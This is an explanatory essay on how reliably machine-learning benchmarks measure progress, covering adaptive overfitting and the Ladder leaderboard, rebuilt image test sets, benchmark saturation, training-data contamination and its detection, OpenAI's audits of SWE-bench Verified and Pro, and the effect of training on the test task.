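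The inflation grows roughly in proportion to √(k/n). Ten times as many submissions would raise the attacker's score to about 71%, while the bound for models chosen in advance would rise only from 2.3 to 2.5 points. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 answers, of which 4,000 counted towards a public leaderboard. The final list got a strongly inflated score on the leaderboard but did no better than guessing on the other 8,000 answers.

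### The Ladder

Limiting what a leaderboard reveals can prevent most of this. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, states a "leaderboard principle": researchers care only about whether a model improved on the previous best. A leaderboard can therefore ignore the exact scores of all the other models. Its error is

max over t of | min(R(f₁), …, R(f_t)) − R_t |

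where R(f_i) is the true error rate of the i-th model and R_t is the error rate that the leaderboard shows after t submissions. This is the largest gap, at any point in the competition, between the posted record and the true performance of the best model so far.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, posts a new score only if it beats the old record by a set margin, and rounds the score to a multiple of that margin. Suppose the margin is one percentage point and the record is 80%. If a model scores 80.6%, the leaderboard still shows 80%. If a model scores 81.4%, the leaderboard shows 81%. In the random-answer attack, the competitor can no longer tell which of the unsuccessful lists were slightly better than chance.

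The proof works by counting the possible sequences of posted scores. With a one-point margin, the record can improve only about 100 times, which limits the number of sequences. Each sequence leads the competitor to particular models. The models from all the sequences form a long but finite list that does not depend on the test questions, so the bound for models chosen in advance applies to the whole list. Blum and Hardt show that the error is at most of order (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3).

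This guarantee is loose for realistic tests. With 10,000 questions and 1,000 submissions, the full formula still allows an error of about 16 points at the best choice of margin (for d = 0.05). Its main strength is that a million submissions would raise the error only to about 19 points. The Ladder did much better in the simulated attack, where its bias was about as large as expected from the luckiest of the random lists. For that simulation, Blum and Hardt used a version that sets the margin automatically and posts a new score only when the improvement exceeds the typical chance difference between the two models.

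They also aimed for something easier than accurate scores for every model. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) explains that, under a standard assumption about which computations are hard, no efficient method can use n test questions to give even roughly accurate scores for more than about n² models when each model can depend on earlier scores. Hardt's improved version adds random noise to the comparisons and the posted scores, so that the error shrinks like 1/n^0.4 instead of 1/n^(1/3). For 10,000 questions, ignoring constants and logarithms, the error would be 2.5 points instead of 4.6.

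Blum and Hardt also reran a real competition from Kaggle, a platform where teams compete to make the best predictions, using 1,785 submissions that judged the quality of photographs. The Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's ordinary leaderboard, with only a few neighbouring places changing in the top ten. There was little overfitting for the Ladder to prevent, which was an early sign that people who compete on benchmarks behave very differently from the imaginary attacker.

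### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 is a good practical case for studying adaptive overfitting. Models must sort tiny photographs into ten classes, such as frogs, trucks and ships. According to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt's essay on why benchmarks have worked, more than 15,000 papers report results on it, and each may involve many unpublished evaluations. Even with one model per paper, k would be larger than n and the worst-case formula √(k/n) would exceed 100%, so in theory the scores could have become unrelated to the ability to recognise images.

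In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this by collecting new images that no model had seen. They matched the new images as closely as possible to the source of the original test set. Accuracy fell by 4 to 10 points across a broad range of models.

Those drops are too large to come from selecting the luckiest of many models fixed in advance, because the bound on that effect for 15,000 such models is only about 2.6 points. Either researchers had adapted their models to the old test images or the new images were different. Adaptation should cause the largest drops in recent models, since their designers had seen the most earlier scores. But the more recent models with higher original scores showed smaller drops. Recht and colleagues therefore concluded that adaptive overfitting was an unlikely cause and that the models were sensitive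 to tiny natural changes in the images.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), by the same group, extended the experiment to ImageNet. The researchers collected new images by repeating the procedure that had produced each dataset, then evaluated a wide range of models on those images.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in accuracy on the new test | 3 to 15 points | 11 to 14 points |
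| Gain on the new test for each point gained on the old one | 1.7 points | 1.1 points |
| Order of the models | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |

Each additional point on the old test came with a gain of more than one point on the new test. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old images, that gain should have been less than one point.

A slightly harder test can produce this whole pattern. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of the old images are easy and half are hard. An older and a newer model both get 99% of the easy images right, but the older model gets 80% of the hard ones and the newer model gets 90%, so their overall scores are 89.5% and 94.5%. If 80% of the images in the rebuilt test are hard, the scores become 83.8% and 91.8%. Both models drop, but the newer one drops less, so its lead grows from 5 points to 8 even though neither model has overfit.

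The rebuilt test sets make it unlikely that overfitting grew over the years and was mistaken for progress. They do not rule out all overfitting, because if every model's old score were inflated by the same two points, the models would still rank in the same order and their gains would still carry over to the new test. The absolute scores were less reliable. Someone who took a 90% score on ImageNet as the accuracy to expect on similar photographs would have been wrong by more than ten points.

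### Kaggle competitions and school arithmetic

Kaggle offers a cleaner comparison because it divides each test set into two parts. Teams see their scores on the public part during the competition, and their scores on the private part decide the final ranking. Both parts come from the same collection, so they are less likely to differ in difficulty than the original and rebuilt image tests.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, led by Rebecca Roelofs, compared the public and final rankings of more than 100 competitions held over several years. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting. The result matches, on a much larger scale, what Blum and Hardt saw in the photograph competition.

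However, Kaggle limits how often teams can submit and ranks them at the end on answers they could not use for feedback, so a team gains little by tuning its model to chance patterns in the public part of the test set. A company testing its own model can run a benchmark as often as it likes and then advertise the result. The Kaggle study is therefore good evidence about competitions with these safeguards, but weaker evidence about tests without them.

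The best-known rebuilt test for language models is GSM1k, described in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote more than 1,000 new school arithmetic problems to match GSM8K, a popular benchmark. Some models scored up to about 8 points lower on the new problems, while many of the leading ones dropped very little. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's own questions tended to drop more. This suggests that leaked questions caused some of the drop, because selecting models by score alone would not make them better at reciting the test.

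### Why reuse did less harm than theory allowed

Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers protect benchmarks without meaning to. Researchers who use a test only to check whether their latest model is well above the previous best are in effect following the Ladder. They build on a model when it shows a large improvement, and otherwise learn little from the test.

I think this only partly describes how research works, because people who run a benchmark themselves see every score, including the small differences that the Ladder would hide.

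Similarity between models also reduces the gain from luck. In the photograph competition, the best submissions used related methods and failed on roughly the same cases. If the 1,000 versions in the earlier example agreed on 95% of questions, any two could differ only on the remaining 500. The typical chance difference between their scores would then be about 0.22 points, compared with 0.57 if their errors were independent, and the luckiest version would gain about half a point instead of 1.3.

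The stability of rankings, which Hardt's essay emphasises, extends beyond rebuilt tests. The order of popular models on CIFAR-10 largely matches their order on ImageNet, and the ImageNet order carries over to many other datasets. As an extreme check, researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to differ from ImageNet in everything except size. They trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, and the ranking was the same as on ImageNet.

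ImageNot is stronger evidence than the rebuilt ImageNet test alone. The rebuilt test shows that a trained model keeps its advantage on new photographs of the same kind. ImageNot shows that designs that did better on ImageNet also did better when researchers trained them on different data, so competition on one benchmark had produced ideas that were useful elsewhere.

Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians recommended locking test sets away, but researchers put them online and evaluated on them repeatedly. He thinks the field got away with neglecting the theory "mostly by sheer luck" and may be less lucky with language models. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he now considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable.

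### What changes with language models

Researchers in the ImageNet era knew what their models had trained on, but outsiders usually don't know this about language models, and some models may have seen more test-like material than others. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt argues that this can distort rankings as well as scores, because a worse model may rank higher if it trained on more of that material. He suggests giving every model the same additional training on examples of the task before testing it, so that differences in earlier training matter less.

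Combining many tasks into a single ranking creates another problem. The ranking works like an election in which the tasks are the voters, and it can have the same paradoxes. For example, adding a weak model can change the order of the top models, even though those models haven't changed. Hardt reports that the more diverse the tasks, the more sensitive the combined ranking is to such irrelevant changes. The stable order of models on ImageNet is therefore poor evidence that today's combined rankings are equally stable.

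The 2018 and 2019 rebuilds are old, and they covered models built for a single task. The 2026 study of 89 pairs of original and changed programming tasks is a more recent check of the same general kind, and its results are less reassuring. But it does not separate adaptive overfitting from training on similar tasks, and either would produce the drop it found.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studies CORE-Bench Hard, a saturated benchmark that tests whether AI agents can reproduce computational results from scientific code. It continues to use the benchmark rather than replacing it with a harder version, as researchers often do when accuracy saturates. It examines whether agents used shortcuts, how reliable they are, whether their success extends to cases outside the benchmark's usual range, and how much of the result comes from the software around the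 model. The image rebuilds, by contrast, checked only whether accuracy carried over to new images of the same sort.

### Saturation across 60 language benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues looked for features of benchmarks that predict saturation. In their index, exp(−R²), R is the gap between the first and fifth models divided by its standard error. Suppose those models score 95% and 93% on a test with 400 questions. The study treats the test as if it had √400 = 20 questions, so the standard error is

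√((0.95 × 0.05 + 0.93 × 0.07) / 20) = 0.075

R is then 0.02 / 0.075, or about 0.27, and the index is about 0.93, which counts as very high saturation. If the formula uses all 400 questions, the standard error is 0.017, R is about 1.19 and the index is about 0.24, which counts as low.

The researchers compared groups of benchmarks and fitted a statistical model of the index to find out what distinguished the 29 saturated benchmarks from the other 31. A benchmark's age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors, and benchmarks with more questions were less saturated.

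Part of the size effect comes from the formula, though. If the scores stay at 95% and 93% and the test grows from 400 questions to 250,000, the index falls from 0.93 to about 0.17. This drop reflects a real advantage, since larger tests separate close models better, but it doesn't show whether larger tests are harder to overfit.

The age effect is also ambiguous. The average index was 0.51 for the youngest group of benchmarks, 0.52 for the middle group and 0.60 for the oldest. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, although age was a consistent predictor in the combined analysis. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers repeatedly optimise against a fixed target until the top scores converge, but they say they cannot identify the cause from their data. Developers have also had more time to improve models' real ability at the tasks in older benchmarks, which would produce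 the same trend.

The study could have missed a stronger trend because of how it selected benchmarks. It included only tests with reasonably current results for several models, which excludes saturated tests that developers have abandoned and whose leaderboards no longer update. Old tests are more likely to have been excluded this way.

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public benchmarks and those whose questions are kept private, and they advise benchmark makers against relying on private tests alone. In the slides for their conference talk, they make the stronger claim that private test sets have "no protective effect" once people know what kinds of questions the sets contain.

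This is too strong for the evidence, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If half of public benchmarks saturate and privacy cuts the risk from 50% to 25%, there is still a 26% chance that at least two of four private tests would saturate, matching or exceeding the public rate. If privacy had no effect, there would be a 6% chance that none of the four would saturate (0.5⁴), so even that result would not have met the usual 5% standard in a simple count. The study is compatible with privacy having no effect and with it having a large one.

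A better theoretical reason to doubt that privacy is enough is that developers can still adapt to a test from the score they receive after each submission. Hiding the questions stops developers from training on them, but the random-answer attack works without seeing any questions. A private test therefore also needs limits on feedback, such as a cap on submissions, coarser scores or new questions. Akhtar and colleagues recommend regular updates and rotating hidden subsets, which would also help reduce adaptive overfitting.

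Saturation is also the wrong measure of whether keeping a test private prevents overfitting, because models that master a subject will score near the top of private and public tests alike. A better comparison would be whether scores on fresh questions drop less for benchmarks that had been kept private than for public ones.

Who writes the questions may matter more. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and some, including BIG-Bench Hard, still distinguished between the leading models after long use. But the groups differed significantly in age, with crowdsourced tests older on average, and Akhtar and colleagues caution that this could account for some of the difference in saturation.

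## Test questions and near-copies in the training data

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or their equivalents. It can happen even if the developer never looks at the benchmark.

### How questions get into the data

Test questions can enter a language model's training data during pretraining or post-training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. In post-training, the developer trains it further on worked examples and on tasks with automatic rewards.

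Many benchmarks are on the web because their makers published them and other people copied and discussed the questions. Some were also built from material already on the web. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for example, are old issues from open-source software projects, so the fixes and the release notes describing them were online before the benchmark existed.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, distinguish deliberately including test questions in training data from carelessly collecting web text that contains them. They argue that easy questions leak more often, because specialists write the hard ones in controlled settings and fewer copies circulate. This is plausible for expert-written exams but not for SWE-bench Verified, whose hard and easy issues are equally public.

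A mistake in post-training can put test questions directly into the training data. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its language model Olmo 3. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched that data and found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a benchmark on which the Olmo team had reported scores. The copies were in the data for the last stage, reinforcement learning, during which the model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9%. The score had already risen from 18% to 28.4% in the previous stage, where the researchers found no copies, so most of the improvement came from something else. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

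### Detecting leaked questions

The oldest check is to search for a run of words, often 13, that appears both in a test question and in the training data. OpenAI used it for GPT-3 in 2020, and developers have published run lengths from 10 to 20 words. The check is easy to evade, even by accident. A 40-word question contains 28 runs of 13 words, and changing the 13th, 26th and 39th words breaks them all.

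Embeddings catch more rewording. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness between two lists a and b is cosine similarity, a·b / (|a| |b|), which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. Choosing a cut-off is difficult. Among the pairs that Spiesberger and colleagues examined, almost none with a similarity below 0.35 were real duplicates, but only 60% to 85% of those above 0.8 were. A low cut-off would delete a lot of harmless text, and a high one would miss many duplicates.

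Both checks need the training data. Outsiders rarely have it, so they often test the model instead. They can give it the first half of a test question and see whether it completes the rest word for word. They can also measure how well it predicts the question's text, since models usually predict text better if they have seen it in training. But a model may complete a question correctly because the ending is obvious, and it may predict ordinary sentences well without having seen them.

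*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses a stricter test, which checks whether a model can reproduce questions without being shown any part of them. The researchers gave base models, which have only been pretrained, a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after the answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, answered a problem from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, then wrote out the next four problems in order, with their reference solutions and the original misspelling "examble".

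The researchers tried this on 20 benchmarks and counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the answer. They then recalculated each model's average score with every leaked question marked wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval leaked | GSM8K leaked | GPQA leaked | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 34.6% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
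| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 0% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 0% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 0% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

This is very strong evidence that ERNIE trained on some of these tests, but the adjusted scores exaggerate how much the detected leaks helped. ERNIE's HumanEval score falls from 100% to 3.7% because the method assumes the model could not have solved any leaked problem by itself. A model this capable would surely solve many short programming tasks it had not seen.

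The method can also miss leaks, since a model may have learned from a question without being able to recite it. Matches can occur without a leak, too. All four models reproduced 12% to 15% of WinoGrande because the test uses pairs of sentences that differ by one word, and a model given one sentence can work out the other.

Another approach compares a model's scores on the original questions with its scores on paraphrases. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, checked this method on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. It detected 75% of the models trained in the standard way on the original test questions, but none of those trained on paraphrases. A model that has memorised the paraphrases does at least as well on them as on the originals, so the method does not flag it. Comparing scores on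 the paraphrases with scores on newly written questions did reveal the contamination.

### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3

Besides paraphrases, near-copies include semantic duplicates, which are training examples worded differently from a test question but solved in the same way. For example, one task in MBPP, a benchmark of beginners' programming problems, is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a string. Olmo 3's training data includes the task of finding the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers in a list. The two tasks share few words, but the same procedure solves both if each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1.

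Spiesberger and colleagues call training on such examples soft contamination. They searched for it in four steps:

1. They computed embeddings for all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text in total.
2. For each test problem, they found the most similar texts in each of five datasets and picked 100 candidates from each.
3. They had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judge whether each candidate was a duplicate.
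4. They had a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, recheck the pairs that the first had flagged.

They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. Standard filters together removed only 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. The best single filter, a search for matching 50-character strings that OpenAI used for GPT-4, removed 6.5% and 0.3%.

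The researchers consider their counts lower bounds, because they searched little of the pretraining data and their judge missed some duplicates. But false matches could inflate the counts, because each problem has hundreds of chances to match. If the judges wrongly accepted 1% of unrelated pairs, about 63% of problems would have at least one false match after 100 independent comparisons (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The researchers used the second judge to limit such errors.

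The MBPP result is fairly safe from this problem because the closest match was a duplicate for about 90% of its problems. For CodeForces, the closest match was a duplicate for only 28.4% of problems, so the 75.9% figure depends more on the judges' accuracy.

The answer also depends on how broadly we define a duplicate. In 63% of the confirmed CodeForces pairs, the two problems were different but had the same underlying algorithm. About 25% were near-verbatim copies or simple rewordings. A student who learns a method from one problem and recognises that it solves another has learned something useful, and most people would not call this cheating. Same-algorithm pairs undermine a benchmark meant to show that a model can invent methods, but they do much less harm to one meant to show that it can write working programs.

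### Training on half a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues split benchmarks in half to measure how duplicates affect scores. They trained Olmo 3 on copies or duplicates of one half, then tested it on the original questions from both halves and on a related benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote worked solutions for the training examples. One of the benchmarks, MuSR, consists of long murder mysteries that the model has to solve.

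| Benchmark | Training | Half it trained on | Unseen half | Related test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| | Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| | Semantic duplicates | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| | Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| | Paraphrases | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| | Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
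| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

The clearest result is from MuSR, where scores rose by more than 20 points on both halves of the test while the score on a related test of detective stories barely moved. The researchers call this shallow generalization. Training on other texts with similar embeddings produced almost no gain, so a similar topic was not enough to raise scores much.

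The unseen half improved as much as the other half, which memorised answers cannot explain. The model seems to have learned how to solve this type of mystery. Training on new mysteries that matched no test question might have worked just as well, but the experiment did not test this. Part of the gain came from the quality of the worked solutions, since scores were about four points lower with a weaker teacher model.

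The other two benchmarks fit the pattern less well. On ZebraLogic, exact copies helped but semantic duplicates did not, and one heavily altered set of puzzles lowered the scores by more than eight points. Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of this test, so many of the "unseen" puzzles were not new to it. On MBPP, semantic duplicates raised the score on the related HumanEval test by 11.7 points, more than they raised the score on MBPP itself. This looks like a real improvement in programming.

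### A realistic number of duplicates

Training only on duplicates is an extreme case, so Spiesberger and colleagues also tried to reproduce a natural amount of duplication. Of the 0.1% of texts most similar to an MBPP problem, about 40% were duplicates, or about 4 duplicates of each problem per 10,000 training examples. They trained three models on 10,000 ordinary examples, then repeated the training with 500 of these replaced by four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries. The table shows the scores on the other 125 mysteries, which had no duplicates in the training data.

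| Model | Before training | Ordinary data | With semantic duplicates | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 49.8% | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.2% | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.1% | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

After ten passes through the data, the duplicates had added 10 to 11 points in each case. After five passes, they had already given Qwen3.5 a 12.6-point lead on the unseen mysteries, but Olmo 3 had gained nothing from them. Part of Olmo 3's later advantage came from a decline in the version trained on ordinary data.

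The starting scores also matter because all three models began close to 50%, the score expected from guessing between each mystery's two suspects. Teaching a model to attempt a puzzle at all may be easier than improving one that already does well. The amount of duplication is realistic for beginners' programming tasks, which are common on the web, but the researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo 3 data they searched.

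The evidence that the gains do not transfer is weak, as the researchers acknowledge. Olmo 3 scores 28% on the related detective test, where guessing gets about 24%, so the test is too hard to show a modest improvement. The related test for ZebraLogic consists of science questions, which better logic might not help answer. The trained version of Qwen3 did improve a little on the detective test. All the models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial systems, which may learn more general lessons from the same examples.

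Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that benchmark gains are "confounded (and so partially shallow), not that they are illusory". They also take seriously the objection that shallow generalization may be enough in practice, because models trained on examples of every common task would be useful even if they coped badly with unfamiliar ones.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

A model gets credit for a task in SWE-bench Verified if its code passes hidden tests. In February 2026, OpenAI, which had helped create the benchmark, stopped reporting scores on it. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations.

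OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because an older model, o3, did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%, most of them of two kinds:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests insisted on details that a correct solution did not need. One looked for a function named `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the task description.
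- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

These faults lower the score a model can reach without inside knowledge. About 82 of the 138 tasks were faulty, which is 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If no model could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest score without it would be about 83.6%. This figure is rough because a model can sometimes guess the missing detail.

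Passing a faulty test is much better evidence than passing a sound one that a model has already seen the task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has an 80% chance of passing a sound test if it has never seen the task and a 95% chance if it has. Having seen the task then makes a pass only about 1.2 times as likely. On a faulty test, the chances might be 5% and 50%, so having seen the task makes a pass 10 times as likely.

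GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. These tasks are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, about as much as the best score had gained in the previous six months. In one task, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description did not ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. The model may have learned this from Django's public release notes without being trained on the benchmark, but the information still dates from after the point in the project's history where the task is set.

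OpenAI also looked for direct signs of memorisation. It had GPT-5 question three models from different companies for up to 15 turns per task, trying to draw out details that they could not have inferred. All three reproduced parts of some tasks or their reference fixes:

- GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one task from a short snippet of its description.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word.
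- Gemini 3 Flash gave the changed code and the exact line numbers for a task that the prompt identified only by its number.

GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them by accident, so a separate model checked the conversations for leaks. The examples show that all three models' training data included some of the material, but not how many tasks were affected or how many points this added.

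*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports similar signs in a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on a benchmark of command-line tasks. While working, the model stated rules from the hidden tests in nine of 63 tasks, compared with one for its predecessor. In one task, to harmonise a tune in the style of Bach, it listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests would check. Textbooks give standard ranges for the four voices, so this could be an informed guess. A guess is a less likely explanation for an earlier finding, in which researchers edited a task to contradict a hidden rule and the model they tested still followed the old rule.

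### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* notes that the benchmark has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, whereas SWE-bench Verified has only Python tasks. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's recommendation lasted five months, and in July 2026 it published a second audit.

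OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. AI agents under human supervision flagged 200 tasks (27.4%), and software engineers flagged 249 (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

A score of 80.3% is possible only because some of the broken tasks can be passed. The agents' review found about 30 whose tests check too little and accept incomplete work, leaving 170 that wrongly reject good solutions or mislead the model. A model that passed every task except those 170 would pass 561 tasks and score 76.7%. To reach 80.3%, or 587 tasks, it would also have to pass at least 26 of the 170. It could do this by remembering the original code or guessing well from the surrounding code, or the reviewers may have judged some tasks too harshly.

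The 57-point rise must come mostly from better programming ability or from training on similar tasks, because neither faults nor copied answers explain most of it. The faults were there from the start, so they lowered the early scores too. In its February tests, OpenAI found far fewer signs of contamination in SWE-bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete reference fix.

### Questions written after training

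People who think the gains are real often point out that a model cannot have memorised a question written after its training ended. If newer models also do better on such questions, leaked answers cannot explain that improvement.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) looks for contamination by comparing models from before and after a known date. AIME 2025 is an American mathematics competition for school students, held in February 2025. Models released earlier could not have trained on its questions, but later ones could. The researchers used scores on MATH-500, an older test, to predict scores on AIME:

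logit(AIME) = α + β · logit(MATH-500) + γ · (1 if released after AIME, otherwise 0)

Here logit(p) is ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. If later models had benefited from leaked AIME questions, they should have beaten the prediction, making γ positive. Across 90 results, γ was positive but not statistically significant (p-value = 0.15). A large effect on the typical model therefore looks unlikely, although a modest one is possible. The test is somewhat imprecise because a model released in March 2025 may have finished most of its training before the competition.

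Semantic duplicates weaken the argument from dates. New questions rule out memorised answers but not shallow generalization, because a question written yesterday can have the same solution as thousands of older ones. In the MuSR experiment, the model would still have gained about 20 points on the unseen mysteries if they had been written a year after its training.

### How many points contamination adds

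Finding a leaked question does not show how much it changed the score, because a model may have learned nothing from the question or may have been able to answer it anyway. *LeakScale* (2026) argues that researchers should study contamination as they would a medical treatment, by exposing some models to it and not others, then comparing the results.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports how a small model scored on six mathematics and science benchmarks after different training. The model averaged 42.5% after training on 15,000 clean examples, and 53.3% after training instead on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of all six benchmarks. With 1.2 million clean examples and no leaked questions, it averaged 61.2%, so the much larger clean dataset raised its score more than the leaked questions did.

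Xiao and Cheng found a larger effect, 18.7 points on average, in the models contaminated on purpose. They then examined 47 public models on four benchmarks, where the median effect was zero, 95% of the effects were below 3.5 points, and the largest was 16.4 points, for one model on school arithmetic. Developers' own checks also tend to show small effects. *IronLLM* (2026) reports that removing suspicious questions changed its model's scores by no more than 2.5 points on most benchmarks, though this covers only the overlaps its filters could find.

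These effects are small compared with the gains on many benchmarks. The best score rose by about 40 points in 13 months on Humanity's Last Exam and by more than 90 points in 14 months on FrontierMath Tier 4. Even an effect of 18.7 points would account for about a third of the rise on SWE-bench Pro. However, the experiments used small or old models, and the effect varies a lot between tests. Nobody outside the leading companies can measure how much leaked material those companies' largest models were trained on.

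Contamination matters more when comparing models with similar scores. Xiao and Cheng found that ranking the 47 models by their scores on paraphrases gave almost the same order as ranking them by their scores on the original questions (rank correlation 0.997). Their simulations suggest that half the models would need an unfair advantage of about 16 points before the order changed much. But those models date from 2024 or earlier. Among the four newer base models in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, ERNIE goes from first place to last when its leaked questions count as wrong. It led by about five points, so leaked questions could have put it in first place by adding only slightly more than that to its score.

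## Training for the form of the test

A developer can raise a model's benchmark score by training it on other tasks of the same kind, even if none of them repeats or rewords a benchmark question. Suppose a model knows most of the facts in a multiple-choice exam but has rarely seen a question followed by four lettered options. It may write a sentence instead of choosing a letter, or pick A too often, as small models are known to do. Training on questions from other exams in this format would correct both faults and raise the score, while teaching the model few new facts.

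Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this "training on the test task" and do not consider it cheating (*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, 2025). Some developers, including the makers of Qwen and Olmo, have mixed instructions and example answers into their pretraining data. Others try several mixes of web text and keep the one that gives the best benchmark scores, which can favour test-like text even if nobody looks for it.

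### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the remedy that Hardt recommends, which is to give every model the same extra practice before comparing them. They took 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023, about when developers' reports began to mention such methods. They then fitted the equation

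A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is the model's accuracy, C is the computing power used in pretraining, c is the point at which models start to beat guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead over older models pretrained with the same computing power.

For MMLU, the practice material was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. For GSM8K, the school arithmetic test, it was about 600,000 mathematics problems. The researchers also changed the format of some tests. In the "cloze" format, the prompt contains the question without a list of options, and the evaluator checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation.

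| Test | Format | Newer models' lead | Lead after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Worked answer | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |
| MMLU | Multiple choice | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| MMLU | Cloze | Not significant | – |
| ARC (school science) | Multiple choice | 12.0 points | Not significant |
| ARC | Cloze | Not significant | – |
| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | Multiple choice | 11.4 points | Not significant |
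| HellaSwag | Cloze | Not significant | – |

The newer models' lead almost disappeared after practice, mainly because the older models improved much more. Part of the reason seems to be that the newer models were already better at multiple choice, without knowing more science. On the same ARC questions, they had a large lead when they saw a list of options but no clear lead when they did not. Leaked answers are an unlikely explanation for this difference, because they should have helped in both formats.

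As a further check, the researchers gave the practice to only some copies of the older models. Those copies gained 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. The gap closed again when the researchers trained both sets on the same material.

The result shows that developers had made less progress than it seemed in getting more ability from a given amount of computing power. By the researchers' measure, giving models equal practice shrank that apparent progress to about a sixth of its size. Larger models still scored higher after practice, so the result doesn't show that AI had stopped improving.

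Another possible explanation for the GSM8K result is that working through 600,000 mathematics problems taught the older models real mathematics. In that case, the newer models' lead was a real skill, but one that any developer could add with little extra training. The MMLU result is harder to explain this way, because changing the format removed the lead without any training.

### Later tests of the claim

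All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) also tested whether giving every model the same practice makes benchmarks agree more about which models are better, as it should if unequal practice distorts comparisons. They trained 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 trained models.

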